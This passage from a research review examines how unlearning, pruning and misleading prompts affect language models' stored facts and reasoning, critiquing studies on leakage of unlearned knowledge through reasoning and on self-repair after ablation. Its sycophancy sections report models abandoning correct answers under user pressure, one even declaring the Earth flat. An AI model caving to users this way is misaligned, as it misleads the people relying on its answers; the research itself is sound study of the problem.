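where the sum runs over the entities n that the prompt names, f(n) is the number of times it names each one, and h(n) is the number of steps in the network from n to the nearest central figure. A prompt that names Harry Potter once and a character two steps away once scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

The score therefore reflects the prompt more than the fact behind it. The average entity in the Harry Potter network has about 55 neighbors, so most names are probably within two or three steps of a central character and add between 0.6 and 1 to the score. This makes the score close to a count of the names in the prompt. One published example scores 71.2, which would require at least 72 names under this formula, so either the formula or the example must contain an error.

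Shah and colleagues compared four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before and after two kinds of unlearning. One method trains the model on generic substitutes for the original text, and the other uses gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. The table shows the correlation between a prompt's score and how much factual content the model recalled, with the square of that correlation in the last column.

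| Model | Correlation with recall | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 | 15–26% |
| After substitute-answer training | 0.16 to 0.33 | 3–11% |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2–6% |

The reversal after gradient ascent appeared in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues think that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent repeatedly updates those weights. They think substitute answers only override the output and leave the route to the fact intact.

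A simpler explanation is that gradient ascent trains a model to give bad output whenever a prompt contains names from the forget set. Prompts with more of these names would then trigger this behavior more strongly, regardless of how well connected the fact was. This would also fit the finding that, after gradient ascent, models invented more content in response to high-scoring prompts.

Two problems also complicate the comparison between the methods. Substitute-answer training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's recall of facts about senators only from 55.5 to 50.6 percent, while gradient ascent lowered it to 29.4 percent. An appendix describes the substitute-answer procedure as based on gradient ascent, which contradicts the main text.

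### Rewriting the prompt

To test whether the connections cause the difference in recall, Shah and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. The rewrites were meant to change the score but not the question. The table shows the unlearned models' recall before and after rewriting.

| Change to the prompt | After substitute-answer training | After gradient ascent |
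|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring prompt, names added | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High-scoring prompt, names removed | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The paper's main table labels the first row "Intervene to Low" and the second "Intervene to High", which would reverse the result. The main table is probably mislabeled, because the paper's text and the copy of the table in the appendix support the labels used here.

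The rewrites changed the content of the prompts as well as the score. In one prompt, Ted Kennedy voted against "the bill" because of its cost. The rewritten version named the 2003 Medicare act and three senators who joined Kennedy, and added a concern about privatization. A rewrite in the other direction replaced Clinton, Obama, Biden and Kerry with "several senators". The first rewrite gives the model extra cues, and the second removes the information it needs to identify the event. Either would change recall even in a model that had never undergone unlearning.

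The scoring makes this worse, because the AI judges are asked what percentage of a response is verifiable fact without being shown the fact in question. A model could raise its score by repeating names and events from a longer prompt.

The starting values are also hard to reconcile with the main finding of a negative correlation between score and recall. After gradient ascent, recall was higher on the original high-scoring prompts (0.37) than on the original low-scoring ones (0.13). One possible reason is that the researchers calculated the correlations within each prompt style, while the rewritten prompts came from all four styles.

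The styles were a direct question and three persuasive versions of it, which used an emotional appeal, a logical argument or a claim of authority. For example, one version of a question about Draco Malfoy's school house addressed the model as a school records official. After gradient ascent, the authority version raised recall of Harry Potter facts by 16 to 17 percentage points in every model, and recall of facts about senators by 5 to 17 points. After substitute-answer training, its effect ranged from a 5-point drop to an 18-point gain.

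Authority prompts also had the highest average scores, so if the score explained recall, they should have done worse than direct questions after gradient ascent. The evidence that wording affects recall after unlearning is therefore stronger than the evidence that connections between facts affect it.

### Reaching a fact by another route

In the editing experiments, a model often stated a new fact correctly but failed to use it in a multi-hop question. Unlearning can do the opposite, leaving a model that no longer states the old fact but still uses it. For example, a model made to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France may still have the fact if it can name the continent where he held citizenship.

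In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this kind on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the percentage of the original accuracy that was lost, so a drop from 80 to 20 percent accuracy gives a score of 75. Besides direct questions, they used six types that each require a different pattern of inference to reach the fact. Chain questions link two facts, as in the Louis Joseph example. Elimination questions rule out all the alternatives but one. Modus tollens questions use the rule that if A implies B and B is false, then A is false.

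The table shows forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B for these three types and for direct questions.

| Unlearning method | Direct | Chain | Modus tollens | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task Vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 78.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |
| Attention-Shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −43.9 | 71.0 |

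Task Vector trains a copy of the model on the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. It looks fairly effective on chains, where forgetting reaches 63.5. With modus tollens, forgetting drops to 27.6, so the model kept about 72 percent of its original accuracy. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

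Which type of question is hardest to suppress depends on the unlearning method. Modus tollens questions kept most of their accuracy after Task Vector and NPO but lost nearly all of it after gradient ascent. Elimination questions were hard to suppress with those three methods and easy to suppress with the other three.

Some of these differences must have causes other than surviving facts. After Attention-Shifting, accuracy on modus tollens questions rose above its original level, and unlearning can't have taught the model those facts. Some questions may also be easy to guess, since there are few continents and a model could answer "Europe" because Louis Joseph sounds like a French name. The researchers could separate these explanations by testing a model that had never learned the facts on the same types of question.

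### Deducing a fact from its neighbors

A model can also infer a fact that has actually been removed, so removing only the target fact can't prevent its recovery. For example, a model that no longer knows that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it if it still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, therefore unlearned some of the supporting facts as well. Their method, DUMIC, first searches the original model for chains of facts that imply the target. It asks the model about each person. It also decodes the model's middle layers to find names that the model never writes in its answer. Including these names increased the number of valid chains by 66 percent in one model and 18 percent in the other.

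Unlearning every supporting fact would remove a lot of harmless knowledge, so DUMIC looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose removal breaks every chain. Suppose the model can infer that two Weasley children are siblings through two chains. One uses Arthur's relation to each child, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the other uses Molly's, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7. The four confidences total 3.0. Removing only the lower-confidence fact in each chain breaks both chains, and those two confidences total 1.3.

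The tests used 100 Harry Potter facts with many supporting chains and two models, of 27 and 31 billion parameters, which are larger than most in this field. The first measure in the table is the drop in confidence in the supporting chains, where 1 is the maximum. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong. The second measure is the share of nearby facts that the model answered as before, and the third is the score on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). All the results are for gradient ascent.

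| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts | Qwen: BBH | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts | Gemma: BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

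The minimum cut broke more chains than unlearning the targets alone, and it avoided the collapse that unlearning every supporting fact caused in Gemma. The advantage was small in Qwen because unlearning the targets alone already scored about 0.8.

That score is surprisingly high for a method that leaves the supporting facts out of its forget set. It probably reflects collateral damage to similar facts, which the measure counts as success. When Wang, Niu and colleagues trained only small additions to Qwen's weights, unlearning the targets alone scored 0.109 with gradient ascent and below zero with three of the other four methods. The negative scores mean that the model's confidence in the chains sometimes rose.

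The measure also covers only the supporting facts. It doesn't show whether unlearning removed the model's ability to deduce the target. Because of the compositionality gap, the model may never have made the deduction even when it knew every fact in the chain.

### Written reasoning and simple recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also helps models recall single facts that need no deduction. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, none of which had undergone unlearning. Each model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first.

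The researchers asked each closed-book question 100 times and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. This shows whether the model can produce the correct answer, even if it rarely does. For example, a model that answers correctly 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of giving at least one correct answer in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100).

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. Questions labeled as multi-step or as needing reasoning did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few of them to compare precisely.

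Part of the gain comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent with the filler. On the other set, EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, the benefit on SimpleQA-Verified shrank.

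The content of the reasoning helps too. Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted such lists, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave them to the model with its reasoning switched off. This improved pass@k much more than filler of the same length did.

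Wrong facts in the reasoning have the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was wrong. Some of this difference arises because hard questions make errors more likely in both the reasoning and the answer. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

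These results suggest that a model that fails a closed-book test when it answers immediately may still recall the fact after writing for a while, so a short-answer test can overstate what unlearning has achieved. Likewise, when a model seems to lose a fact after pruning or ablation, the fact may only have become harder to retrieve. The study used only intact models, so how often reasoning recovers unlearned facts is unknown.

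### Unlearning in reasoning models

In models that always write out their reasoning, a fact can also disappear from the answer but still appear in the reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, studied this in distilled Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge and tested for it with multiple-choice questions.

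Their starting point was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which changes a model's internal activity instead of its answers. For a text x, let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer and h₀(x) the activations of the original model at the same layer. The two losses are

L_forget = |h(x) − cu|²

L_retain = |h(x) − h₀(x)|²

where u is a random vector and c sets its length. The first loss turns the model's activity on unwanted text into noise, and the second keeps its activity on other text as it was.

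The researchers then extended RMU by applying the forget loss to written reasoning about the unwanted material and adding a retain loss on worked mathematics problems. The table shows the results in percent. "Leaks" are cases in which an AI judge found relevant information in the reasoning, and the mathematics and science score is the average of AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, RMU | 8B, extended | 14B, original | 14B, RMU | 14B, extended |
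|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions | 61.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Leaks in the reasoning | 72.5 | 19.7 | 1.0 | 86.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 52.7 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 65.7 | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 68.4 |

After ordinary RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but relevant information still appeared in 20 to 31 percent of the reasoning. The judge defined relevant information broadly enough to include ruling out a wrong option, so not all of these cases revealed the answer.

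RMU harmed reasoning more than knowledge in the 14-billion-parameter model, but the reverse was true in the smaller one. The larger model kept 74 percent of its mathematics and science score and 93 percent of its MMLU score, while the smaller model kept 94 percent and 87 percent, respectively. Some of the MMLU loss may be intended, because the test includes questions on subjects such as virology and computer security.

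The choice of method and retain data made much more difference. NPO lowered all three mathematics and science scores of the larger model to zero. The extended method without the worked problems lowered the average to zero in the smaller model and to 16.9 percent in the larger one. With the worked problems, both models came close to their original scores. One likely reason for the collapse is that reasoning about biology and reasoning about mathematics overlap heavily, so turning biology reasoning into noise also disrupts mathematical reasoning unless the retain loss protects it.

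The worked problems hardly changed the MMLU scores, probably because examples can protect a skill but not facts that they don't mention.

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in models that also process images. Existing methods either left private details in the reasoning or severely damaged the reasoning. A detail can leak without appearing word for word. For example, a model that should have forgotten that someone lives in Japan might write that he lives in Tokyo. In one of the paper's examples, a model avoided such leaks only because its reasoning had become incoherent and repetitive, much like the output of heavily pruned models.

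The harm varies just as widely in models that answer more briefly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qian and colleagues found that RMU preserved 99.2 percent of the BBH score, while PALU, which targets the first tokens of an answer, preserved only 49.9 percent. RMU also removed much less of the target knowledge, so it may have spared reasoning mainly because it changed the model less.

The most extreme case is the Gemma model that unlearned its targets and all their supporting facts by gradient ascent. Its BBH score fell from 81.4 percent to zero, while its MMLU score fell only from 76.0 to 73.8 percent. The model could have lost its ability to reason but kept its general knowledge. It could equally have lost the ability to write out an answer, if BBH required written answers and MMLU only required choosing among options. Giving the BBH questions in multiple-choice form would help distinguish these explanations.

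## Misleading prompts against facts and against reasoning

Because misleading prompts leave a model's weights alone, a new conversation starts with every fact and skill intact.

Some of these prompts contradict a fact. For example, a user might insist that someone other than Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, or the prompt might include a document that names another director. Other prompts interfere with reasoning by adding an irrelevant number to an arithmetic problem or a wrong step to a half-finished solution.

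### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

*The Earth is Flat because...* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether persuasive conversation can lead models to accept misinformation. In FlipFlop, another 2023 experiment, ten models changed 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, put nine models under more sustained pressure by telling them three times that a plausible wrong option on a difficult multiple-choice exam question from MMLU-Pro was correct. Some messages only repeated the claim, while others added an argument, an appeal to authority or an emotional appeal. By the end, GPT-4o had abandoned 51 percent of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B 97 percent. On the smaller open models, repetition worked at least as well as any argument.

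Newer models abandon well-known facts much less often. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. After a user pushed a wrong answer three times, the models adopted it in only 1.3 percent of conversations about facts. But these questions were much easier than those in the earlier study, where the nine models answered only 39 percent correctly before any persuasion, so the two results don't show how much models have improved.

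Scripted messages may also understate what a determined user can achieve. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first but declared that the Earth is flat after the user made the disagreement about personal trust.

### Documents that contradict stored facts

A document in the prompt can contradict a model's memory even when no user is pressing the claim, and whether the model should follow the document depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that when models had to answer from a passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory, because it relied on memory instead of the text. When models had to answer from memory, contradictory passages also lowered their scores, especially if the passages were plausible.

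A model may follow a document that contradicts a fact because it never learned the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) checks for this by asking each question without the conflicting document. Under that condition, some small models could almost never name a book's author or a company's founder.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that whether facts that appear often in training resist contradiction better depends on the kind of fact. For stable facts, such as who directed a film, popularity (measured by Wikipedia page views) matters more than how often editors have revised the fact. For facts that change, such as who is prime minister, revision history can matter more.

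*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's changeability was a better predictor of persuasion than its popularity. The models were harder to persuade about changeable facts, even though their training text probably contained several conflicting answers.

### Does confidence protect an answer?

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured confidence by asking seven models the same multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. They calculated the entropy of the answers,

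H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of attempts that chose option a. If a model always chooses the same option, H is 0. If it splits evenly between two, H is 1. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to it, on average.

| Subject | Certain (H = 0) | Uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
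| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Uncertain models changed their answers more often, but even completely consistent ones did so in 10 to 29 percent of cases. These figures include cases in which the first answer was wrong.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that a model's confidence in a correct answer poorly predicted whether it would keep that answer when given a misleading prompt. They tested six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by inserting six lines that each stated the same wrong answer ("The answer is B") without attributing it to anyone. The lines flipped 66.5 percent of correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when they only asked the model to double-check. Among correct answers that a model had given a probability above 99 percent, the lines still flipped between 52 and 70 percent. The models gave their new, wrong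 answers an average probability of 92 percent.

### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell in all 25 models tested, and the benchmark's creators took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight models.

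The original study also added irrelevant clauses to some problems, but Długosz and colleagues did not retest those problems. For instance, adding that Natalia's sister sold 30 clips in April would leave the answer to the clips problem at 72, but a model may add the 30 to it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generates such problems from a graph of quantities. It fixes the path to the solution before adding the distracting quantities, so they cannot affect the correct answer.

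Later tests still show large losses. In *DAGGER* (2026), which uses problems in Bangla, distractors cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.7 to 13.0 percent. Models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20 percent. The losses may be smaller in English, which most models handle better, and the strongest models of late 2026 may also do better.

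A model misled by distracting text may still calculate correctly but use the wrong numbers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small Qwen reasoning model attended far more to the distracting text when it answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on retrieval heads, in which models failed at reasoning because they could not copy the right details from the prompt.

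### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert a mistake into a model's reasoning and have the model continue from there. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to write partial solutions that ended with an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible step. The model under test then continued each solution, either detecting the error or building on it.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that slightly altering a correct first step substantially lowered accuracy. The experiment also added the word "Alternatively" to prompt the models to reconsider. The models sometimes answered wrongly even when the first step contained all the correct reasoning, so the alteration probably did not cause every failure.

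In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had models follow two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and decide whether one ended above a threshold. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with their own text, then had the user object. When the text gave only the correct value and verdict, the model abandoned that answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often than when nobody objected. When the text included the full correct working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points.

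When the working contained an error, Sonnet 4.6 corrected it in 57 percent of replies to one objection and 38 percent of replies to another. When the working was correct, the model wrongly abandoned it in only 6 and 4 percent of replies, so it was checking the steps at least some of the time. The protective effect of correct working was less clear on new problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, usually changed its answer without any visible calculation.

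### The same pressure on facts and puzzles

Yang and colleagues used the same scripted messages for facts and logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model uses a list of clues to work out which pet each person owns. For each wrong answer that the user pushed, they calculated the fewest clues needed to rule it out. The table shows how often the eight models adopted the user's answer.

| Question | Wrong answer adopted |
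|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, one clue needed | 6.4% |
| Puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed | 29.7% |
| Puzzle, 12 or 16 clues needed | 48.0% |

Many of the models could not solve the harder puzzles even without a misleading prompt, which may be partly why reasoning looks far easier to undermine than recall here. The figures include conversations in which a model had already given a wrong answer different from the user's. On harder puzzles that a model reliably solved, it adopted the user's answer in 3.5 percent of conversations (11 of 310), compared with 35.5 percent on those it could not solve. *BrokenMath* (2025) found a similar pattern in advanced mathematics, where most models accepted false theorems more often when they could not solve the original problem.

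With reasoning at its maximum setting, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the harder puzzles and never adopted the user's answer. The results exclude some of Sonnet's longest replies, which ran out of space. In conversations recorded at both settings, the rate of adopting the user's answer fell by 7.8 percentage points for Sonnet and 12.5 for Luna.

Hu and Qu's smaller models show no such gap between facts and logic. The six inserted lines flipped 72.6 percent of correct answers on TruthfulQA and 70.1 percent on a set of logic puzzles. But TruthfulQA is a weak test of recall, and many of the correct puzzle answers may have been guesses because the models had to choose an option without any working.

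Tan and colleagues' flip rates by subject allow another comparison, though the averages probably include versions of Llama that the team had trained to handle persuasion.

| Subject | Correct before persuasion | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| History | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Law | 23.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 23.0% | 69.0% |

The flip rate is higher in mathematics than in history, but law has a similar flip rate to mathematics, and the models started with almost the same accuracy in both. The gap between mathematics and history may therefore reflect how well the models knew each subject rather than a difference between reasoning and recall.

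More reasoning may help less with facts than with puzzles, since a model can check a puzzle answer against the clues but can't work out an arbitrary fact. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a user stated a false belief about a factual question. Initially uncertain answers became wrong more often with reasoning switched on, in 56.1 percent of cases for Qwen.

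The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that a chain of thought did not reliably both protect correct answers and allow corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models have enough space to finish reasoning, pushback leads them to correct mistakes more than to abandon correct answers.

### Flip rates and accuracy drops

Persuasion studies usually report flip rates and distractor studies usually report drops in accuracy, so the same damage can look very different in each. GPT-4o flipped 51 percent of its correct answers under persuasion, but its accuracy fell by only 28.5 points, from 55.9 to 27.3 percent, because it had answered many questions incorrectly before the persuasion. The Qwen model in *DAGGER* lost 40.7 points from a starting score of 53.7, so it must have lost at least 76 percent of its correct answers. The share could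 be higher, because any wrong answers that became correct would have offset some of the losses.

Even with converted scores, the two kinds of pressure differ, because a persuasive user proposes a particular wrong answer while a distractor only makes the right one harder to find. The comparison would also need facts and reasoning problems of matched difficulty.

### Firmly stored but readily abandoned

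A model's resistance to misleading prompts depends largely on how much it relies on the prompt, while its resistance to losing a fact when researchers remove weights depends on how it stores that fact. Tan and colleagues increased the first kind of resistance by training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of rejecting false claims, which lowered its flip rate from 96.7 to 6.6 percent. The model's knowledge stayed almost the same, with accuracy before persuasion moving from 37.4 to 36.5 percent. However, the trained model also accepted only 14.4 percent of valid corrections, down from 98.7 percent.

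Models can also differ greatly in how readily they abandon answers they know. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only exam questions that a model still answered correctly after the answer options were swapped. An objection with no supporting argument then flipped 38.6 percent of these answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 percent in Mistral-7B and 0.8 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

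Facts that resist misleading prompts may even be more vulnerable to changes to a model's weights. Facts about chief executives, which change often, were among the most damaged by the curvature edit, yet changeable facts seem to be the hardest to override with a contradictory document. These results come from different models and different facts. Researchers could test the relationship directly by taking a set of factual questions that a model answers correctly, recording which answers change under persuasion, then pruning the model and checking whether it gets the same questions wrong.

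## Why some knowledge and skills survive damage

A model can often still recall most trivia after a layer is removed, but the same removal ruins its arithmetic. A curvature-based edit harmed both trivia recall and arithmetic but preserved performance on logic puzzles. Some explanations attribute such differences to how a model's parts are arranged, and others to how much training each ability received, but none fits all the results.

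### Copies and steps

Suppose damage leaves each part of a model working with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the model has three copies of a fact and needs only one, it loses the fact only when all three fail, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the fact survives with probability 0.992. A four-step calculation with only one copy of each step survives only if all four steps do, which has probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With three copies of each step, that probability rises to 0.992⁴, or about 0.97.

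| What the model needs | Each part survives 80% of the time | Each part survives 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 80% | 50% |
| Any one of three copies | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Any two of three parts | 89.6% | 50% |
| Four steps in a row | 41% | 6% |
| Four steps, three copies of each | 97% | 59% |

The third row matters because each backup may do only part of the job. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines attention heads that push image-reading models towards a remembered answer when a picture contradicts it. Disabling all 21 such heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed some answers, and for 85.5 percent of those, disabling any single head did not produce the change. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent. The Qwen heads mostly made partial contributions that added up, rather than acting as complete copies of one another.

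The calculation fits the finding that removing one critical layer lowers mathematics scores far more than trivia scores. It doesn't fit the results for logic puzzles, which also take several steps but survived the curvature edit, and it doesn't explain why the same edit harmed plain two-digit sums. Damage to individual steps compounds over a long chain, but the chain's length doesn't determine whether those steps are damaged. After pruning removed 40 percent of its weights, the 70-billion-parameter Llama kept about 90 percent of its score on competition mathematics but less than half of its score on multi-hop questions. If a competition solution took 100 dependent steps, each step would have had to survive with probability 0.999 to keep 90 percent of the score.

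The parts of a real model are also not independent. Suppose each of the three copies still survives 80 percent of the time, but half of the failures come from a layer they all need, such as one that recognizes the subject's name. The fact then survives with probability 0.90 instead of 0.992. Sharing makes a chain more likely to survive. If all four steps use the same calculating neurons, they survive or fail together, and the chain survives with probability 0.8 instead of 0.41. This case is realistic because Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for counting months.

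A model that writes out its reasoning may recover from a failed step. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, corrected some of the errors that researchers planted in its written reasoning.

### Repair after an ablation

Independence also fails when losing one part changes what the others do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the damage was to middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

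Such self-repair could explain why trivia recall survives the loss of most layers, but it is less dependable than the 70 percent suggests. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families and tested them on ordinary text. They compared how much each head directly adds to the correct token's score with how much that score drops when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation.

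Perhaps 30 percent of the repair came from rescaling. Before a model scores the next token, it divides the residual stream vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so dividing by the smaller length makes every other contribution larger, even if no other part of the model duplicates what the head did.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the remaining repair doesn't require one either. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal λ from these neurons between 1 (normal) and −1 (the value for the opposite verdict) and measured how much other parts of the network contributed. For most of them, the contribution E followed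 a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ

Suppose b is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, where λ is 1, this part contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal removed (λ = 0), it contributes 1. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a gain of 3 and might call the part a backup, although it had only stopped opposing a signal that was no longer there. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues chose these parts because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In a smaller test, GPT-2 Small had to pick the right name from a sentence. The signal could reach ten attention heads, and the contributions of seven changed linearly with its strength. All seven opposed it.

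Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. It also showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. So when researchers remove a layer, the next one has less to cancel, which may reduce the damage.

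Repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They disabled heads that copy the right name from the prompt, and compared the models at the point where those heads had contributed 0.5 to the difference between the two names' scores. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was still about 0.38 short. One reason is that other components in the smaller model had been pushing much harder against the right name, so they could offset more of the loss by pushing less.

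This may be consistent with the pruning studies, even though larger models generally lost less in them. Gupta and colleagues matched the initial damage, whereas the same degree of pruning may do less initial damage to a larger model. They also tested copying from a prompt, so their result may not apply to stored facts. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model restored only about a third of the loss, compared with the 70 percent reported for facts in Chinchilla.

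Copying can fail completely even when a model starts to compensate for the damage. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) masked the heads a model was using to copy at each step. Other heads began to copy, but accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

Disabling parts one at a time can also miss real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that a backup head can look as unimportant as an irrelevant one while the main heads still work. Its method removes the main heads first, then looks for heads whose removal now does more damage than before. It is still an assumption that facts have more backups than sums, and running this test on matched facts and sums would show whether they do.

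### Many documents or a few

An ability might also survive because a model learned it from many different texts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, back to training documents. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered the slope of a line, linear equations, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

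Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence(x) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here f is the log probability of the model's answer, L(x) is the loss on document x, and H is the curvature of the training loss, approximated with a refinement of K-FAC. A document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. Because of H⁻¹, movement along flat directions counts for more.

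Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though answers to many of the intermediate steps occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The documents that ranked highly often described a method instead. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, but this was mostly not the case for factual questions.

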